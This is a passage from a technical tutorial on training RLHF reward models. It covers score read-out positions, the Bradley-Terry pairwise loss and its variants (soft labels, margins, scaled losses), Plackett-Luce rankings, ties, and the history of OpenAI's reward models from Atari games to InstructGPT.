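score     = head(H[row, last])                   # one score per row
```

This works with padding on either side. Pooled read-outs also need the mask, because an average that includes padding changes with the length to which the batch is padded.

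### Using the EOS token as padding

Some language models have no padding token, so developers often reuse the EOS token as padding. This can make the true end of a response indistinguishable from the padding after it.

The text-classification classes in Hugging Face's Transformers library use token IDs, not the attention mask, to choose where to read the score. Recent versions read it at the rightmost token that differs from the padding token set in the model's configuration. If EOS is also the padding token, this rule skips the real EOS and reads the score at the word or full stop before it. The reward model still trains, but without the marker that helped in Anthropic's experiment. If deleting the EOS token from a single text leaves the score exactly the same, the head was not reading that token.

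Older versions of the library looked for the first padding token and read the score from the position before it. This can fail when the EOS token is also the padding token and ends every turn of a chat, because the first match may be at the end of the user's question. The two responses in a pair then receive identical scores, and the loss stays at 0.693 throughout training. The rule has since changed, so developers should check their installed version's code.

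The EOS token is also a poor neutral filler once a model has learned to evaluate text there. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) estimated how much each token contributed to a process reward model's score by replacing the token with a filler. Policies trained on the resulting rewards reached 53.8% accuracy with the reward model's separate padding token as the filler and 50.3% with EOS, the worst of the four fillers tested. The paper's explanation is that EOS adds a signal related to evaluation, when a filler should only remove information.

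The remedy is a separate padding token. Many vocabularies have unused special tokens that can serve as one, which avoids adding a row to the embedding table. The developer has to set the padding token in both the tokenizer and the model's configuration. The Transformers classes raise an error for a batch of several texts if the configuration has no padding token, and setting the padding token to EOS to avoid that error reintroduces the fault.

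### Losing the end of the response

When truncation cuts off the end of a response, it also removes the end marker, so the head reads the last token before the limit, often in the middle of a sentence. If the prompt alone fills the available space, both responses are cut entirely and get identical scores. Less severe truncation shows up as lower accuracy on long examples, so it helps to count the inputs that don't end with the marker and to measure accuracy by length.

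Adding the marker back after truncation fixes the position, but it also makes an unfinished response look complete, and the model may learn that long responses are broken. Dropping pairs that exceed the limit is safer if there are few of them. With long conversations, the developer can remove the oldest turns and keep the response intact. Rastogi similarly shortens only the passage under judgment and always keeps the questions and options, which contain the positions that the head reads.

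In reinforcement learning, a policy can also reach its length limit before producing an EOS token. The training code needs a fixed rule for these responses. If it adds an EOS token before scoring, the reward model scores the fragment as if it were a finished answer. If it adds nothing, the head computes the score at a kind of position that may never have appeared in its training data.

### Template and formatting mismatches

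Chat templates sometimes add tokens after the marker that ends a turn. The template for Qwen models, for example, adds a line break, which becomes the last non-padding token. This does little harm if it always happens, because the line break also follows the complete response and is the same every time. But if the reward model trains on text with the line break and then scores policy responses that stop at the marker, the head computes the score from a different token than it did in training.

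A similar fault occurs when the template is set to prepare the model for its next reply. The template then adds the opening of a new assistant turn after the response, and the head computes the score from the end of that opening. Another common mistake is to apply the template and then let the tokenizer add its usual special tokens, which can put two start-of-text tokens at the beginning. Some tokenizers add a start token but no EOS token, so text formatted without a template may have no end marker.

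These faults shift the scores between the training code and the reinforcement learning code. Accuracy on the held-out comparisons stays normal because they are formatted the same way as the training data. The most direct check is to pass one prompt and response through both programs and compare the token IDs, which should be identical through the last position. Printing the last few tokens as text also makes an extra line break or turn opening easy to see.

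The accuracy lost to a mismatch depends on the change, and few measurements have been published for reward models. An experiment by Rastogi gives a rough idea from a related design, which chooses an answer by comparing the final hidden state with the vectors for the option letters. A model trained with uppercase letters answered 76.1% of the questions in a reading test correctly, but only 67.4% when the test used lowercase letters. A model trained with lowercase letters from the start reached 69.2%, so the mismatch explains only about two points of the drop. The rest comes from the language model's greater familiarity with uppercase labels. A reward model could lose more or less than this, so the simplest precaution is to save the formatting function with the weights and use it everywhere.

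## The pairwise loss and how it trains the score

Training the reward model requires a loss, a number that falls as the scores come to agree with the annotators' choices. One can be derived from maximum likelihood. Let r_w be the score of the response the annotator chose and r_l the score of the rejected one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of that choice is sigmoid(r_w − r_l). If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these values over all pairs, and maximum likelihood selects the parameters that make this product largest.

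Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum without moving its maximum. Reversing the sign and averaging gives a quantity to minimise, to which each pair contributes

loss = −log sigmoid(r_w − r_l)

Lambert points out that the logarithm has to come before the averaging. Suppose one model gives the annotators' choices in two pairs probabilities of 99% and 1%, while another gives both 50%. Both models average 50%, but the probability of seeing both choices is about 1% under the first and 25% under the second.

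The definition of the sigmoid gives the loss a second form:

−log sigmoid(r_w − r_l) = log(1 + e^(r_l − r_w))

Ouyang and colleagues use the first form, and Askell and colleagues use the second. In code, calling a built-in log-sigmoid function is safer than computing the sigmoid and then its logarithm, because if r_w is far below r_l, the computer may round the sigmoid to zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

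### How one pair moves the scores

Let d = r_w − r_l be the gap between the scores. The derivative of log(1 + e^(−d)) with respect to d is −(1 − sigmoid(d)). Since d rises with r_w and falls with r_l,

∂loss/∂r_w = −(1 − sigmoid(d)) and ∂loss/∂r_l = +(1 − sigmoid(d))

For each pair, gradient descent pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down with equal weight. That weight is 1 − sigmoid(d), the probability the model gave to the annotator preferring the rejected response.

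In the egg example, answer A scored 2.0 and answer B 0.5. The gap of 1.5 gives a loss of 0.20 and a weight of 0.18, so training on this pair changes the scores little. A pair with a gap of −1, where the model scored the rejected response higher, has a loss of 1.31 and a weight of 0.73, four times the weight of the first pair. The weight is 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as the model gets a pair more badly wrong, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* is mistaken when it describes the gradient as largest for pairs with similar scores.

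The update to the network also depends on how far apart the two responses' hidden states are. With a linear head, the gradient for the head's weights is −(1 − sigmoid(d)) · (h_w − h_l), where h_w and h_l are those hidden states. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) draws attention to the second factor, h_w − h_l. If two pairs have the same score gap d, but the hidden states in one are ten times as far apart, that pair produces a head update ten times as large. A refusal and a harmful answer differ in almost every way, so they tend to produce a large update. The update is small for two solutions that differ in one digit, even though the model may need more training on pairs like these.

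### When the data can be separated perfectly

Suppose some setting of the head scores the chosen response higher than the rejected one in every training pair. Doubling the head's weights doubles the gap between the two scores in each pair and lowers every loss. Doubling them again lowers the losses further, so no finite setting is best. Unless training stops or something constrains the weights, the gaps grow without limit.

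Repeated votes would prevent this. If 73 of 100 people chose A over B, the loss for that pair would be lowest at a gap of log(73/27), or about 1. But preference datasets usually contain one label per pair, so the loss treats a single vote as unanimous. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks language models by users' votes. Chatbot Arena had 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models, whereas a response in a preference dataset typically appears in just one comparison. Conflicting votes on similar pairs can still keep the gaps finite, because the same parameters compute every score. A large network can weaken this effect by memorising individual pairs.

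The gap grows more slowly as it widens, because the gradient weight falls to 0.007 at a gap of 5 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10. But on new data, a gap of −8 gives a loss of 8. Validation loss can therefore rise while accuracy stays the same, because the model misranks the same pairs by wider gaps. The larger scores also weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward during PPO.

The usual precaution is to stop early. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, trained a 70-billion-parameter reward model on 6,766 pairs and found that more than one pass drastically raised the validation loss and lowered the RewardBench score. But Malik and colleagues often got their best results from two passes. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, also makes the best gap finite, because the penalty keeps rising as the weights grow while the remaining reduction in the loss shrinks towards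 zero.

### Wrong labels and honest disagreement

Random labelling errors shrink the fitted gaps between scores. If people would choose A over B 95% of the time, the correct gap is 2.9. If 10% of the labels are then flipped at random, A wins only 86% of the recorded comparisons and the fitted gap falls to 1.8. A still scores higher as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped.

That calculation assumes many labels for the same pair. When each pair has only one label, a wrong label can do more damage. At a gap of 3, a correctly labelled pair has a weight of 0.05 and a mislabelled one has a weight of 0.95, so one error has about as much weight as 20 correct labels. A network that trains for long enough may memorise the error. Consistent errors are worse than random ones. If annotators often choose the longer answer without checking it, the reward model learns to reward length.

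Wang and colleagues filtered noisy judgments before training. They had three to five people judge most pairs and kept the three most similar judgments for each. They then dropped the 10% of tasks on which these judgments were still far apart, and the 22% whose average showed no preference. Agreement, measured by a weighted Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.49 to 0.88. Some of that rise was inevitable because the filtering removed disagreements, and it also removed evidence that some responses are about equally good.

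Apparent noise in annotators' choices can reflect real differences in taste. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry formula by assuming that each response has a true value, and that each annotator adds a personal bias to it and chooses the response with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, the formula contains a sigmoid. A normal distribution gives Thurstone's model, an older alternative with a very similar curve.

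This derivation assumes the same spread of biases for every pair, which fails when people split into groups with opposing preferences. Suppose 60% of annotators always want a short answer and 40% always want a long one. The fitted gap is log(60/40), or 0.41, in favor of the short answer. The gap would be the same if every annotator chose the short answer 60% of the time. A policy trained on the score will favor short answers in both cases, but in the first it will disappoint 40% of users every time. Changing the loss can't fix this while the model gives one score and has no information about the user.

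If preferences are circular, and A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time, the best fit gives all three the same score and therefore predicts 50% for every pair.

The scores can misorder responses even when the preferences don't form a circle. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example in which A narrowly beats both B and C, while B beats C by more. For instance, A might win 52.5% of its comparisons against each of the others, and B might win 62% against C. If all three pairs are equally common, the Bradley-Terry fit gives A a score of about 0.27, B 0.33 and C 0. B gets the highest score because it wins 55% of its comparisons overall, against 52.5% for A. Best-of-n sampling would then return B, although people prefer A to B in direct comparisons.

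### Soft labels and label smoothing

The plain loss treats every choice as certain. A soft label replaces that certainty with a probability q that the response marked as chosen really is preferred:

loss = −q log sigmoid(d) − (1 − q) log sigmoid(−d)

The pair now pushes the scores apart with weight q − sigmoid(d), which becomes negative once the gap is too large. The loss is lowest at d = log(q / (1 − q)), so the gap has a finite target. If four of five annotators chose A, q is 0.8 and the target is 1.39. A tie has q = 0.5 and a target of zero, so the developer can train on the tied pairs that Wang and colleagues threw away. A language model that labels comparisons can also supply q directly.

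Label smoothing uses the same formula with one fixed value of q for every pair. At q = 0.9, the target gap is 2.2. According to *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025), the purpose of label smoothing is to reduce overfitting to wrong labels. But it doesn't identify which labels are wrong, and it lowers the target gap for clear and doubtful pairs alike.

The reported effect of smoothing is small and inconsistent. Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *APLOT*, list results for reward models built on Gemma 2B and trained on 40,000 pairs. Smoothing raised agreement with human judgments on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, from 69.1% to 71.9%, but lowered the RewardBench score from 64.5 to 61.1. When Li and colleagues added 20% label noise to another dataset, average accuracy over three tests was 72.8% with smoothing and 72.4% without. The case for soft labels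 based on real vote shares is stronger, because vote shares carry information about individual pairs that a fixed q lacks.

### Margins and scaled losses

For Llama 2, its 2023 family of chat models, Meta made use of annotators' ratings of preference strength by subtracting a margin m from the gap:

loss = −log sigmoid(r_w − r_l − m)

In Lambert's example, a chosen response rated 5 and a rejected one rated 2 give a margin of 3. The pair's weight stays above 0.5 until the score gap reaches 3, so training separates the two scores more widely than it would for a slight preference. However, the sigmoid of the gap no longer gives the predicted preference probability. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because, according to Lambert, the gains diminished with scale.

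Wang and colleagues proposed moving m outside the logarithm:

loss = −m log sigmoid(r_w − r_l)

They set m to 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". A pair with m = 3 has the same effect as three copies of an ordinary pair. Here is how strongly each version pushes the scores apart at the two gaps worked out earlier:

| Loss | Weight on the pair | At a gap of +1.5 | At a gap of −1 |
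|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 − sigmoid(d) | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Label smoothing, q = 0.9 | 0.9 − sigmoid(d) | 0.08 | 0.63 |
| Margin, m = 3 | 1 − sigmoid(d − 3) | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Scaled, m = 3 | 3 · (1 − sigmoid(d)) | 0.55 | 2.19 |

Wang and colleagues object to the margin loss because it pushes almost as hard on a correctly ordered pair as on a wrongly ordered one, whereas the scaled loss still pushes harder on the wrongly ordered pair. For a correctly ordered pair with a gap of 1 and m = 3, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. Wang and colleagues suspect that losses as high as the margin loss here can pull the model away from correct predictions.

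Wang and colleagues tested all three losses on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. When they trained it directly on the comparisons, the plain and margin losses both scored 91.5 on RewardBench and the scaled loss scored 92.7. They then repeated the test starting from a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings, which scored 93.0 before training on the comparisons. Afterwards it scored 92.7 with the plain loss, 93.0 with the margin loss and 93.7 with the scaled loss. The scaled loss scored highest both times, but by about a point, and Wang and colleagues chose the learning rates and the checkpoints to report by their RewardBench scores, which can produce small differences by chance.

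Recent papers still weight the loss by preference strength. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) multiplies the loss by 1, 3 or 10 according to the difference in quality, but calls the multiplier a margin. Anyone reproducing a "margin loss" should check where the term appears in the formula. *AdaJudge* (2026) uses the square root of the preference strength, which reduces the extra weight on strong preferences. It also multiplies the loss by a power of 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability of the annotator's choice. This focal term reduces the influence of easy pairs, but it also gives mislabelled pairs an even larger share of the training signal.

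### Adaptive margins

Several papers from 2025 estimate the margin during training, so that annotators need not provide ratings. Li and colleagues compare the chosen and rejected responses in a batch and compute a cost for each combination:

cost = γ · similarity + (1 − γ) · (1 − sigmoid(gap))

Similarity is the cosine similarity of the hidden states, and γ balances the two terms. A γ of 0.5 worked best in the paper's tests. Optimal transport, which matches two sets of points at the lowest total cost, then provides the weights for summing these costs into a margin for each pair. The margin is large when two responses are alike and the model gives them nearly equal scores.

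This is nearly the reverse of Llama 2's approach, which gave the largest margins to the clearest preferences. Li and colleagues want training to focus on hard pairs. But some pairs are hard because the responses are equally good, and a large margin then forces apart scores that should be close.

The reported gains are large for small models but less impressive at 8 billion parameters. On Gemma 2B, the method scored 74.1 on RewardBench, against 64.5 for the plain loss and 66.1 for a fixed margin of 1, though Li and colleagues took those baseline figures from an earlier study. With 20% label noise, it averaged 76.2% on the three tests, against 72.4% for the plain loss. Their model trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 92.1, between two existing reward models of the same size that scored 91.8 and 92.5. Further training of the stronger one with the adaptive margin raised its score to 94.4,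 but the extra training itself could explain some of the gain, because there was no matching run with the plain loss.

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, instead ask annotators which of two preferences is stronger. If the preference for A over B is stronger than the preference for C over D, the current gap between C and D becomes the margin for A and B:

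loss = −log sigmoid([r(A) − r(B)] − [r(C) − r(D)])

The code treats the second bracket as a constant. Otherwise, training could lower the loss by reversing the scores of C and D.

Chittepu and colleagues tested the idea with DPO instead of a reward model, so their results are only indirect evidence here. Their best version classified about 8 percentage points more test pairs correctly than the nearest baseline. But it gained accuracy on weak preferences and lost it on strong ones, and the model could write worse responses despite its higher overall accuracy. Accuracy counts every pair equally, but mistakes on strong preferences matter more to users.

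Lambert concludes that no modification of the loss has become standard. The plain loss is still a strong baseline, and Liu and colleagues used it for Skywork-Reward-V2. If reliable strength ratings are available, the scaled loss is the easiest variant to try because it only adds a multiplier. It also outperformed the margin loss in a direct comparison.

### Replacing the pairwise loss with a classifier

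Sun and colleagues question whether the reward model needs to predict preference probabilities. To pick the best of several responses, it only has to put them in the right order. Any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward, such as its cube, preserves that order. They call this requirement order consistency, and the Bradley-Terry loss is just one way to pursue it.

Their alternative is an ordinary classifier. It breaks up the pairs, labels every chosen response 1 and every rejected response 0, and minimises

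loss = −log sigmoid(s_w) − log(1 − sigmoid(s_l))

where s_w and s_l are the classifier's outputs before the sigmoid. These outputs then serve as rewards. If the classifier gets both responses in a pair right, their order is also right, so reducing classification errors reduces ordering errors. In effect, the classifier estimates how likely a response is to win against a random opponent. It ignores the actual opponent, so an excellent answer that loses to a slightly better one gets the same label as a terrible answer. In exchange, the developer can use almost any classification software, including decision trees.

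The theory assumes only that annotators make fewer mistakes when the true difference is larger, but its guarantee holds only if the model's ordering matches more than 85% of the annotators' labels. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other 73% of the time. If they each made independent errors at the same rate on every pair, that rate would be about 16%, and even a perfect scorer would match only about 84% of the labels.

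The experiments therefore matter more than the guarantee. Sun and colleagues ran over 12,000 configurations with responses from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without fine-tuning. Existing reward models served as the annotators, with adjustable error rates from 5% to 38%. The new scorers were small neural networks or decision trees that took fixed text embeddings as input. They were tested on the quality of the response they scored highest out of 500.

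With 40,000 comparisons and moderate noise, the classifiers generally selected better responses than the Bradley-Terry models. Their performance also fell less as the error rate rose, and they stayed ahead with as few as 5,000 comparisons. The Bradley-Terry models were better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. By the rough estimate above, InstructGPT's labels would have a higher error rate than that, in the range where the classifiers did better.

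Switching to the classifier on this evidence would be premature, because Sun and colleagues didn't train a whole transformer or use the scores in PPO. PPO depends on the size of the scores as well as their order, so a transformation that preserves the order can still change what the policy learns. The classifier is most promising for a small scorer on frozen features, trained with noisy labels and used to select among finished responses.

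Neither loss requires the two responses to answer the same prompt, and Sun and colleagues also tested comparisons across prompts. These improved the results, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar in quality, because cross-prompt pairs differed more in quality and so were labelled with fewer errors. But their annotators were reward models, which can score any response on one scale. People may have no consistent way to compare responses to different prompts, such as a good egg recipe and a mediocre poem.

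## Turning a ranking of several responses into pairs

Annotators often judge more than two responses at once, because reading the prompt takes time and someone who has already read it can judge four answers with less effort than two separate pairs would take. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) give this reason for showing annotators four options in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank between four and nine responses to each prompt.

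A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. If an annotator ranks A > B > C > D, the pairs are A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D. Each pair has a chosen and a rejected response, so the developer can train on it with the ordinary pairwise loss.

People can reliably rank only a limited number of responses. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) cites earlier research that recommends asking for preferences over no more than seven options. InstructGPT's longest rankings had more than seven responses, but its annotators first rated each response separately from 1 to 7, which gave them a rough order to start from.

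### Why shuffled pairs overfit

When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data. They attribute this to repetition, since each response in a ranking of K responses appears in K − 1 pairs and can contribute to K − 1 separate updates. A response from a nine-way ranking appears eight times in one pass, and their reward models already overfitted quickly when trained for more than one pass.

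Suppose the network first trains on the pair A over B and raises A's score by memorising some peculiarity of its wording. This also lowers the loss on A over C and A over D, although the network has learned nothing about why the annotator liked A. A single annotation mistake can also affect several pairs. If an annotator misreads the best of nine responses and ranks it last, eight pairs get the wrong label.

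The pairs also contain less evidence than the same number of independent comparisons would, because once an annotator has put A above B and B above C, A must also rank above C.

### Keeping a prompt's pairs together

Ouyang and colleagues solved the problem by making each prompt, with all its pairs, a single element of the batch. The loss for one prompt is

loss = −[2 / (K(K − 1))] · Σ log sigmoid(r_w − r_l)

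where the sum runs over every pair in the ranking and the factor in front divides by the number of pairs. All the pairs now contribute to the same update, so one pass through the data uses each response once. Ouyang and colleagues report much better accuracy and loss on validation data, without giving the size of the improvement. Their remedy changed the grouping of the updates and the weight of each prompt together, so the result doesn't show how much each change contributed.

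Grouping also saves computation. A response's score doesn't depend on the other responses, so the network can process each response once and use the score in all K − 1 pairs. Scoring 36 pairs separately would take 72 forward passes, whereas the grouped version needs nine. In code, the loss for one prompt is:

```
scores = score_all(prompt, responses)          # K numbers, one pass each
gap    = scores[:, None] - scores[None, :]     # gap[i, j] = score i - score j
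keep   = rank[:, None] < rank[None, :]         # i strictly above j; 1 = best
loss   = -log_sigmoid(gap[keep]).mean()        # one value per prompt
```

Comparing ranks automatically leaves out pairs of tied responses. If an annotator ties all K responses, no pairs remain and the mean is undefined, so the code should skip that prompt.

InstructGPT's batches contained 64 prompts. That makes 384 comparisons if every prompt has four responses and 2,304 if every prompt has nine, before subtracting the tied pairs, which Ouyang and colleagues dropped. With nine responses per prompt, a batch contains 576 different responses. A developer who switches from separate pairs to rankings should set the batch size in prompts, because 2,304 comparisons from 64 prompts are much less varied than 2,304 comparisons from 2,304 different prompts.

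The problem doesn't arise in datasets where each response appears in only one comparison, which Sun and colleagues describe as typical. It does arise if a developer samples several responses to a prompt, has a language model judge them and shuffles the resulting pairs.

### How one ranking moves the scores

Suppose the network gives A, B, C and D the same score at first. The predicted probability for every pair is then 50%, so each pair pushes its winner up and its loser down with a weight of 0.5. A wins three pairs, for a total of +1.5. B wins two and loses one, which leaves +0.5, while C gets −0.5 and D gets −1.5. Dividing by the six pairs gives the pushes on the scores:

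- A: +0.25
- B: +0.083
- C: −0.083
- D: −0.25

Training changes the scores of the best and worst responses most. The middle scores change little because the increases from pairs a response wins partly cancel the decreases from pairs it loses. When all K responses in a ranking have equal scores, the gradient on the top response's score has magnitude 1/K, so it falls to about 0.11 in a ranking of nine.

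The relative weights of the pairs change as the scores separate. If A, B, C and D have reached 2, 1, 0 and −1, the pair A and D has a weight of only 0.05, because the network already predicts that result with 95% confidence. Neighbours such as A and B still have a weight of 0.27. The total push on A has fallen from 0.25 to 0.07, and most of what remains comes from its comparison with B. Training on all pairs therefore first separates the good responses from the bad, then concentrates on pairs with similar scores.

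### Modelling the whole ranking at once

The Plackett-Luce model gives a probability for the complete ranking, so the developer does not have to split it. It treats the ranking as a series of choices in which the annotator picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. For four responses,

P(A > B > C > D) = [a / (a + b + c + d)] · [b / (b + c + d)] · [c / (c + d)]

where a is e raised to A's score, and b, c and d are the same for the other responses. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. If all the scores are equal, the probability is 1/4 · 1/3 · 1/2 = 1/24, as it should be for one of 24 possible orders. With two responses there is only one choice, and the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model. According to Lambert, the early open models Starling 7B and 34B used a loss of this kind.

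Ziegler and colleagues asked only for the best of the four responses, so their loss uses just the first choice:

loss = −log[e^(r_best) / (e^(r_1) + e^(r_2) + e^(r_3) + e^(r_4))]

This is the standard softmax loss for a four-class classifier. The formula printed in their paper lacks the minus sign, so minimising it as written would train the reward model to prefer the responses that annotators passed over. Picking the best of four was hard even for the researchers, who agreed with each other about 60% of the time on two of their tasks, compared with 25% for guessing.

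At equal starting scores, the losses push the four responses as follows:

| Loss | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, divided by the 6 pairs | +0.25 | +0.083 | −0.083 | −0.25 |
| Plackett-Luce, divided by the 3 choices | +0.25 | +0.139 | −0.028 | −0.361 |
| Best of four | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The pairwise loss raises A's score as much as it lowers D's, but Plackett-Luce lowers D's score more than it raises A's. D is available in all three choices and is never chosen, and being passed over lowers a response's score more when fewer responses remain. The best-of-four loss lowers the scores of B, C and D equally because the annotator did not rank them against each other.

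Because of this asymmetry, the Plackett-Luce model depends on people ranking from the top down. Someone who starts by eliminating the worst response makes a different series of choices, and the formula gives their rankings the wrong probabilities.

### What splitting costs

Splitting a ranking treats its pairs as independent, although they are not. The estimate can still be consistent, meaning that it approaches the true scores as the number of rankings grows. If annotators follow the Plackett-Luce model, the probability that A ranks above B is exactly sigmoid(r_A − r_B), whatever other responses are in the list, so each pair has the right probability on its own. The dependence between pairs makes the estimate less precise but does not make it converge to the wrong scores.

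Zhu and colleagues prove this for a reward that is a linear function of fixed features, which corresponds to training only the head of a reward model. The weights estimated with either the split loss or the full Plackett-Luce likelihood converge to the true weights, but the full likelihood gives a smaller error once there is enough data. They confirmed this in a simulation with three features and 10 to 500 rankings, where the full likelihood was more accurate, by a wider margin at K = 9 than at K = 4.

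Their variance formulas show roughly how large the loss is in the simple case where the K responses are equally good and each has its own free score. To reach the same precision as the full likelihood, splitting rankings into pairs needs about 6% more rankings at K = 4 and about 14% more at K = 9. In the same case, the 6 pairs from a four-way ranking carry as much information as about 3.6 independent comparisons, and the 36 pairs from a nine-way ranking carry as much as about 11. Choosing only the best of four gives as much as 1.5. Ranking still collects a lot of information per prompt, but counting pairs overstates the size of a dataset roughly threefold at K = 9.

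*A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (Han and Xu, 2023) extends the consistency result to comparisons of different sizes. It presents the choice between splitting and the full likelihood as a trade-off between precision and computation. For a reward model, the difference in computation hardly matters, because both losses need the same K forward passes and the arithmetic on K scores takes almost no time.

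The better reasons for splitting are practical. The same code handles single pairs and long rankings, and the developer can drop a doubtful pair without discarding the rest. Splitting also doesn't require annotators to rank from the top down. The full likelihood is worth testing on long, complete rankings, but its expected gain is small at K = 4. The proofs and the simulation also don't cover a network whose features change during training.

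### Keeping only some of the pairs

A developer might keep fewer pairs to reduce their overlap. They could keep only pairs of neighbours in the ranking, which determine the whole order, or only the best and worst responses, whose order is least likely to be wrong, but both choices distort the scores.

*Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (Zhao and Xia, 2018) works out exactly which selections of pairs are consistent under the Plackett-Luce model. If a selection compares a response with any response ranked below it, it must compare it with all of them and give those pairs equal weight. The weight can differ between positions in the ranking, and can be zero. Using all pairs meets this condition, and so does comparing the best response with each of the others. Using only neighbouring pairs fails, because the top response is compared with the second but not the third.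 The paper also shows directly that using only the pair of best and worst responses is inconsistent.

A small example shows the direction of the error. Suppose the true scores of A, B and C are 1.39, 0.69 and 0, so that people prefer A to C 80% of the time. With unlimited rankings from the Plackett-Luce model, fitting the Bradley-Terry model to each selection gives these results:

| Pairs kept | Pairs at K = 4 | Pairs at K = 9 | Fitted gap between A and C | Predicted preference for A |
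|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6 | 36 | 1.39 | 80% |
| Best against each other response | 3 | 8 | 1.39 | 80% |
| Neighbours only | 3 | 8 | 1.07 | 74% |
| Best against worst | 1 | 1 | 2.08 | 89% |

Selecting pairs by their positions in the annotator's ranking distorts the apparent gap between two responses, A and C. They are at opposite ends only when the annotator saw a large difference between them, so keeping only pairs from opposite ends exaggerates the gap. Keeping only neighbours shrinks it, because A and C are neighbours more often when the difference seemed small.

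Both faulty selections still rank A, B and C correctly here. A developer who only wants to pick the best of several responses might accept that, especially if annotators often confuse neighbouring responses. But in PPO, the size of the gap between scores matters too.

Comparing the best response with each of the others is consistent only if the Plackett-Luce model is right. Zhao and Xia also analyzed models in which each judgment has normally distributed noise, as in Thurstone's model, and found that only the full set of equally weighted pairs is consistent for those models. Since nobody knows which distribution describes annotators' noise, this favors keeping all the pairs.

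Unequal weights can still help if they depend on the responses' estimated scores instead of their positions in the ranking. In simulations with ten items, Zhao and Xia gave more weight to pairs with similar estimated scores. This reduced the error compared with an earlier splitting method, though an algorithm that works with the whole ranking was even more precise. These weights don't cause the distortion in the table because each pair's weight is the same whichever item wins.

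### Ties and incomplete rankings

InstructGPT's labelling interface encouraged annotators to tie responses of similar quality, but Ouyang and colleagues dropped the tied pairs from training. If B and C tie in the ranking A > B = C > D, five pairs remain. The loss can still push A up and D down, but it contains no direct comparison of B and C, so nothing in this ranking stops their scores from diverging.

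Dropping ties also exaggerates differences. Suppose that out of 100 annotators, 40 prefer A, 20 prefer B and 40 call it a tie. Without the ties, A wins two-thirds of the comparisons and the fitted reward gap is 0.69. If each tie counts as half a win for each response, as with the soft label of 0.5 described for the pairwise loss, A wins 60% and the gap is 0.41.

Ties were common in both the human judgments that Wang and colleagues filtered and the language-model ratings that Malik and colleagues collected, so dropping ties can remove a large share of a ranking's pairs. Keeping ties with a soft label is the better default if annotators used them to mean "equally good". If annotators also used them to mean "I can't tell" or to finish faster, dropping them may be safer.

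A ranking can also be incomplete because the annotator only sorted the responses into groups, for example by separating two good responses from two bad ones without ordering either group. Two responses then form a pair only if they land in different groups, which again favors pairs that seemed far apart. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) warns against using every pair a partial ranking implies and weighting them all equally, because the error then stays above zero even with unlimited data. The paper describes ways to choose pairs that avoid this bias, but asking for a complete order is simpler if the responses are short enough.

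### Rankings of different lengths

When K varies between prompts, the developer has to decide how much each ranking should count. InstructGPT's loss gives rankings equal weight by dividing each one's loss by its number of pairs. Lambert points out that without this division, prompts with more responses would dominate the loss. For example, a nine-way ranking would count six times as much as a four-way one.

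Giving each prompt equal weight prevents a few heavily sampled prompts from dominating, but it makes little use of the extra information in a long ranking. In the equal-quality example above, nine ranked responses provide as much information as three times the number of independent comparisons that four provide. The Plackett-Luce loss falls between the two extremes because it adds one term per choice, which gives eight terms for nine responses and three for four. A developer who splits rankings into pairs can get the same ratio by multiplying each prompt's average loss by K − 1.

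When a ranking contains ties, the code above divides by the number of pairs that remain, whereas the published formula divides by K(K − 1)/2. With one tie in a four-way ranking, the initial push on A is 0.30 under the first rule and 0.25 under the second, and the difference grows with the number of ties. If only one of 36 pairs remains, the first rule gives that pair as much weight as a complete ranking, so dividing by the full number of pairs is safer when ties are frequent.

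## OpenAI's reward models from Atari games to InstructGPT

InstructGPT's reward model is based on a method for training simulated robots and game-playing agents. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI, at first working with DeepMind, adapted that method to language models and published four versions of it.

| Recipe | What people judged | Human judgments | Reward model | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
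| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Two clips of 1–2 seconds | 700 per robotics task, 5,500 per Atari game | Three small networks, averaged | At every time step |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Four continuations or summaries | From 5,000 for style, up to 60,000 for summaries | GPT-2, 774 million parameters | Once per text |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Two summaries | About 65,000 | GPT-3 design, 1.3 and 6.7 billion | Once per text |
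| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Rankings of four to nine responses | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | GPT-3, 6 billion | Once per text |

### Scoring every moment of a game

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. These tasks already have reward functions, but the researchers hid them from the agents and used them only to measure the results. They also removed indirect clues about the reward by blacking out the score on the Atari screen and preventing robotics episodes from ending early, because ending an episode when the robot falls over reveals that falling is bad.

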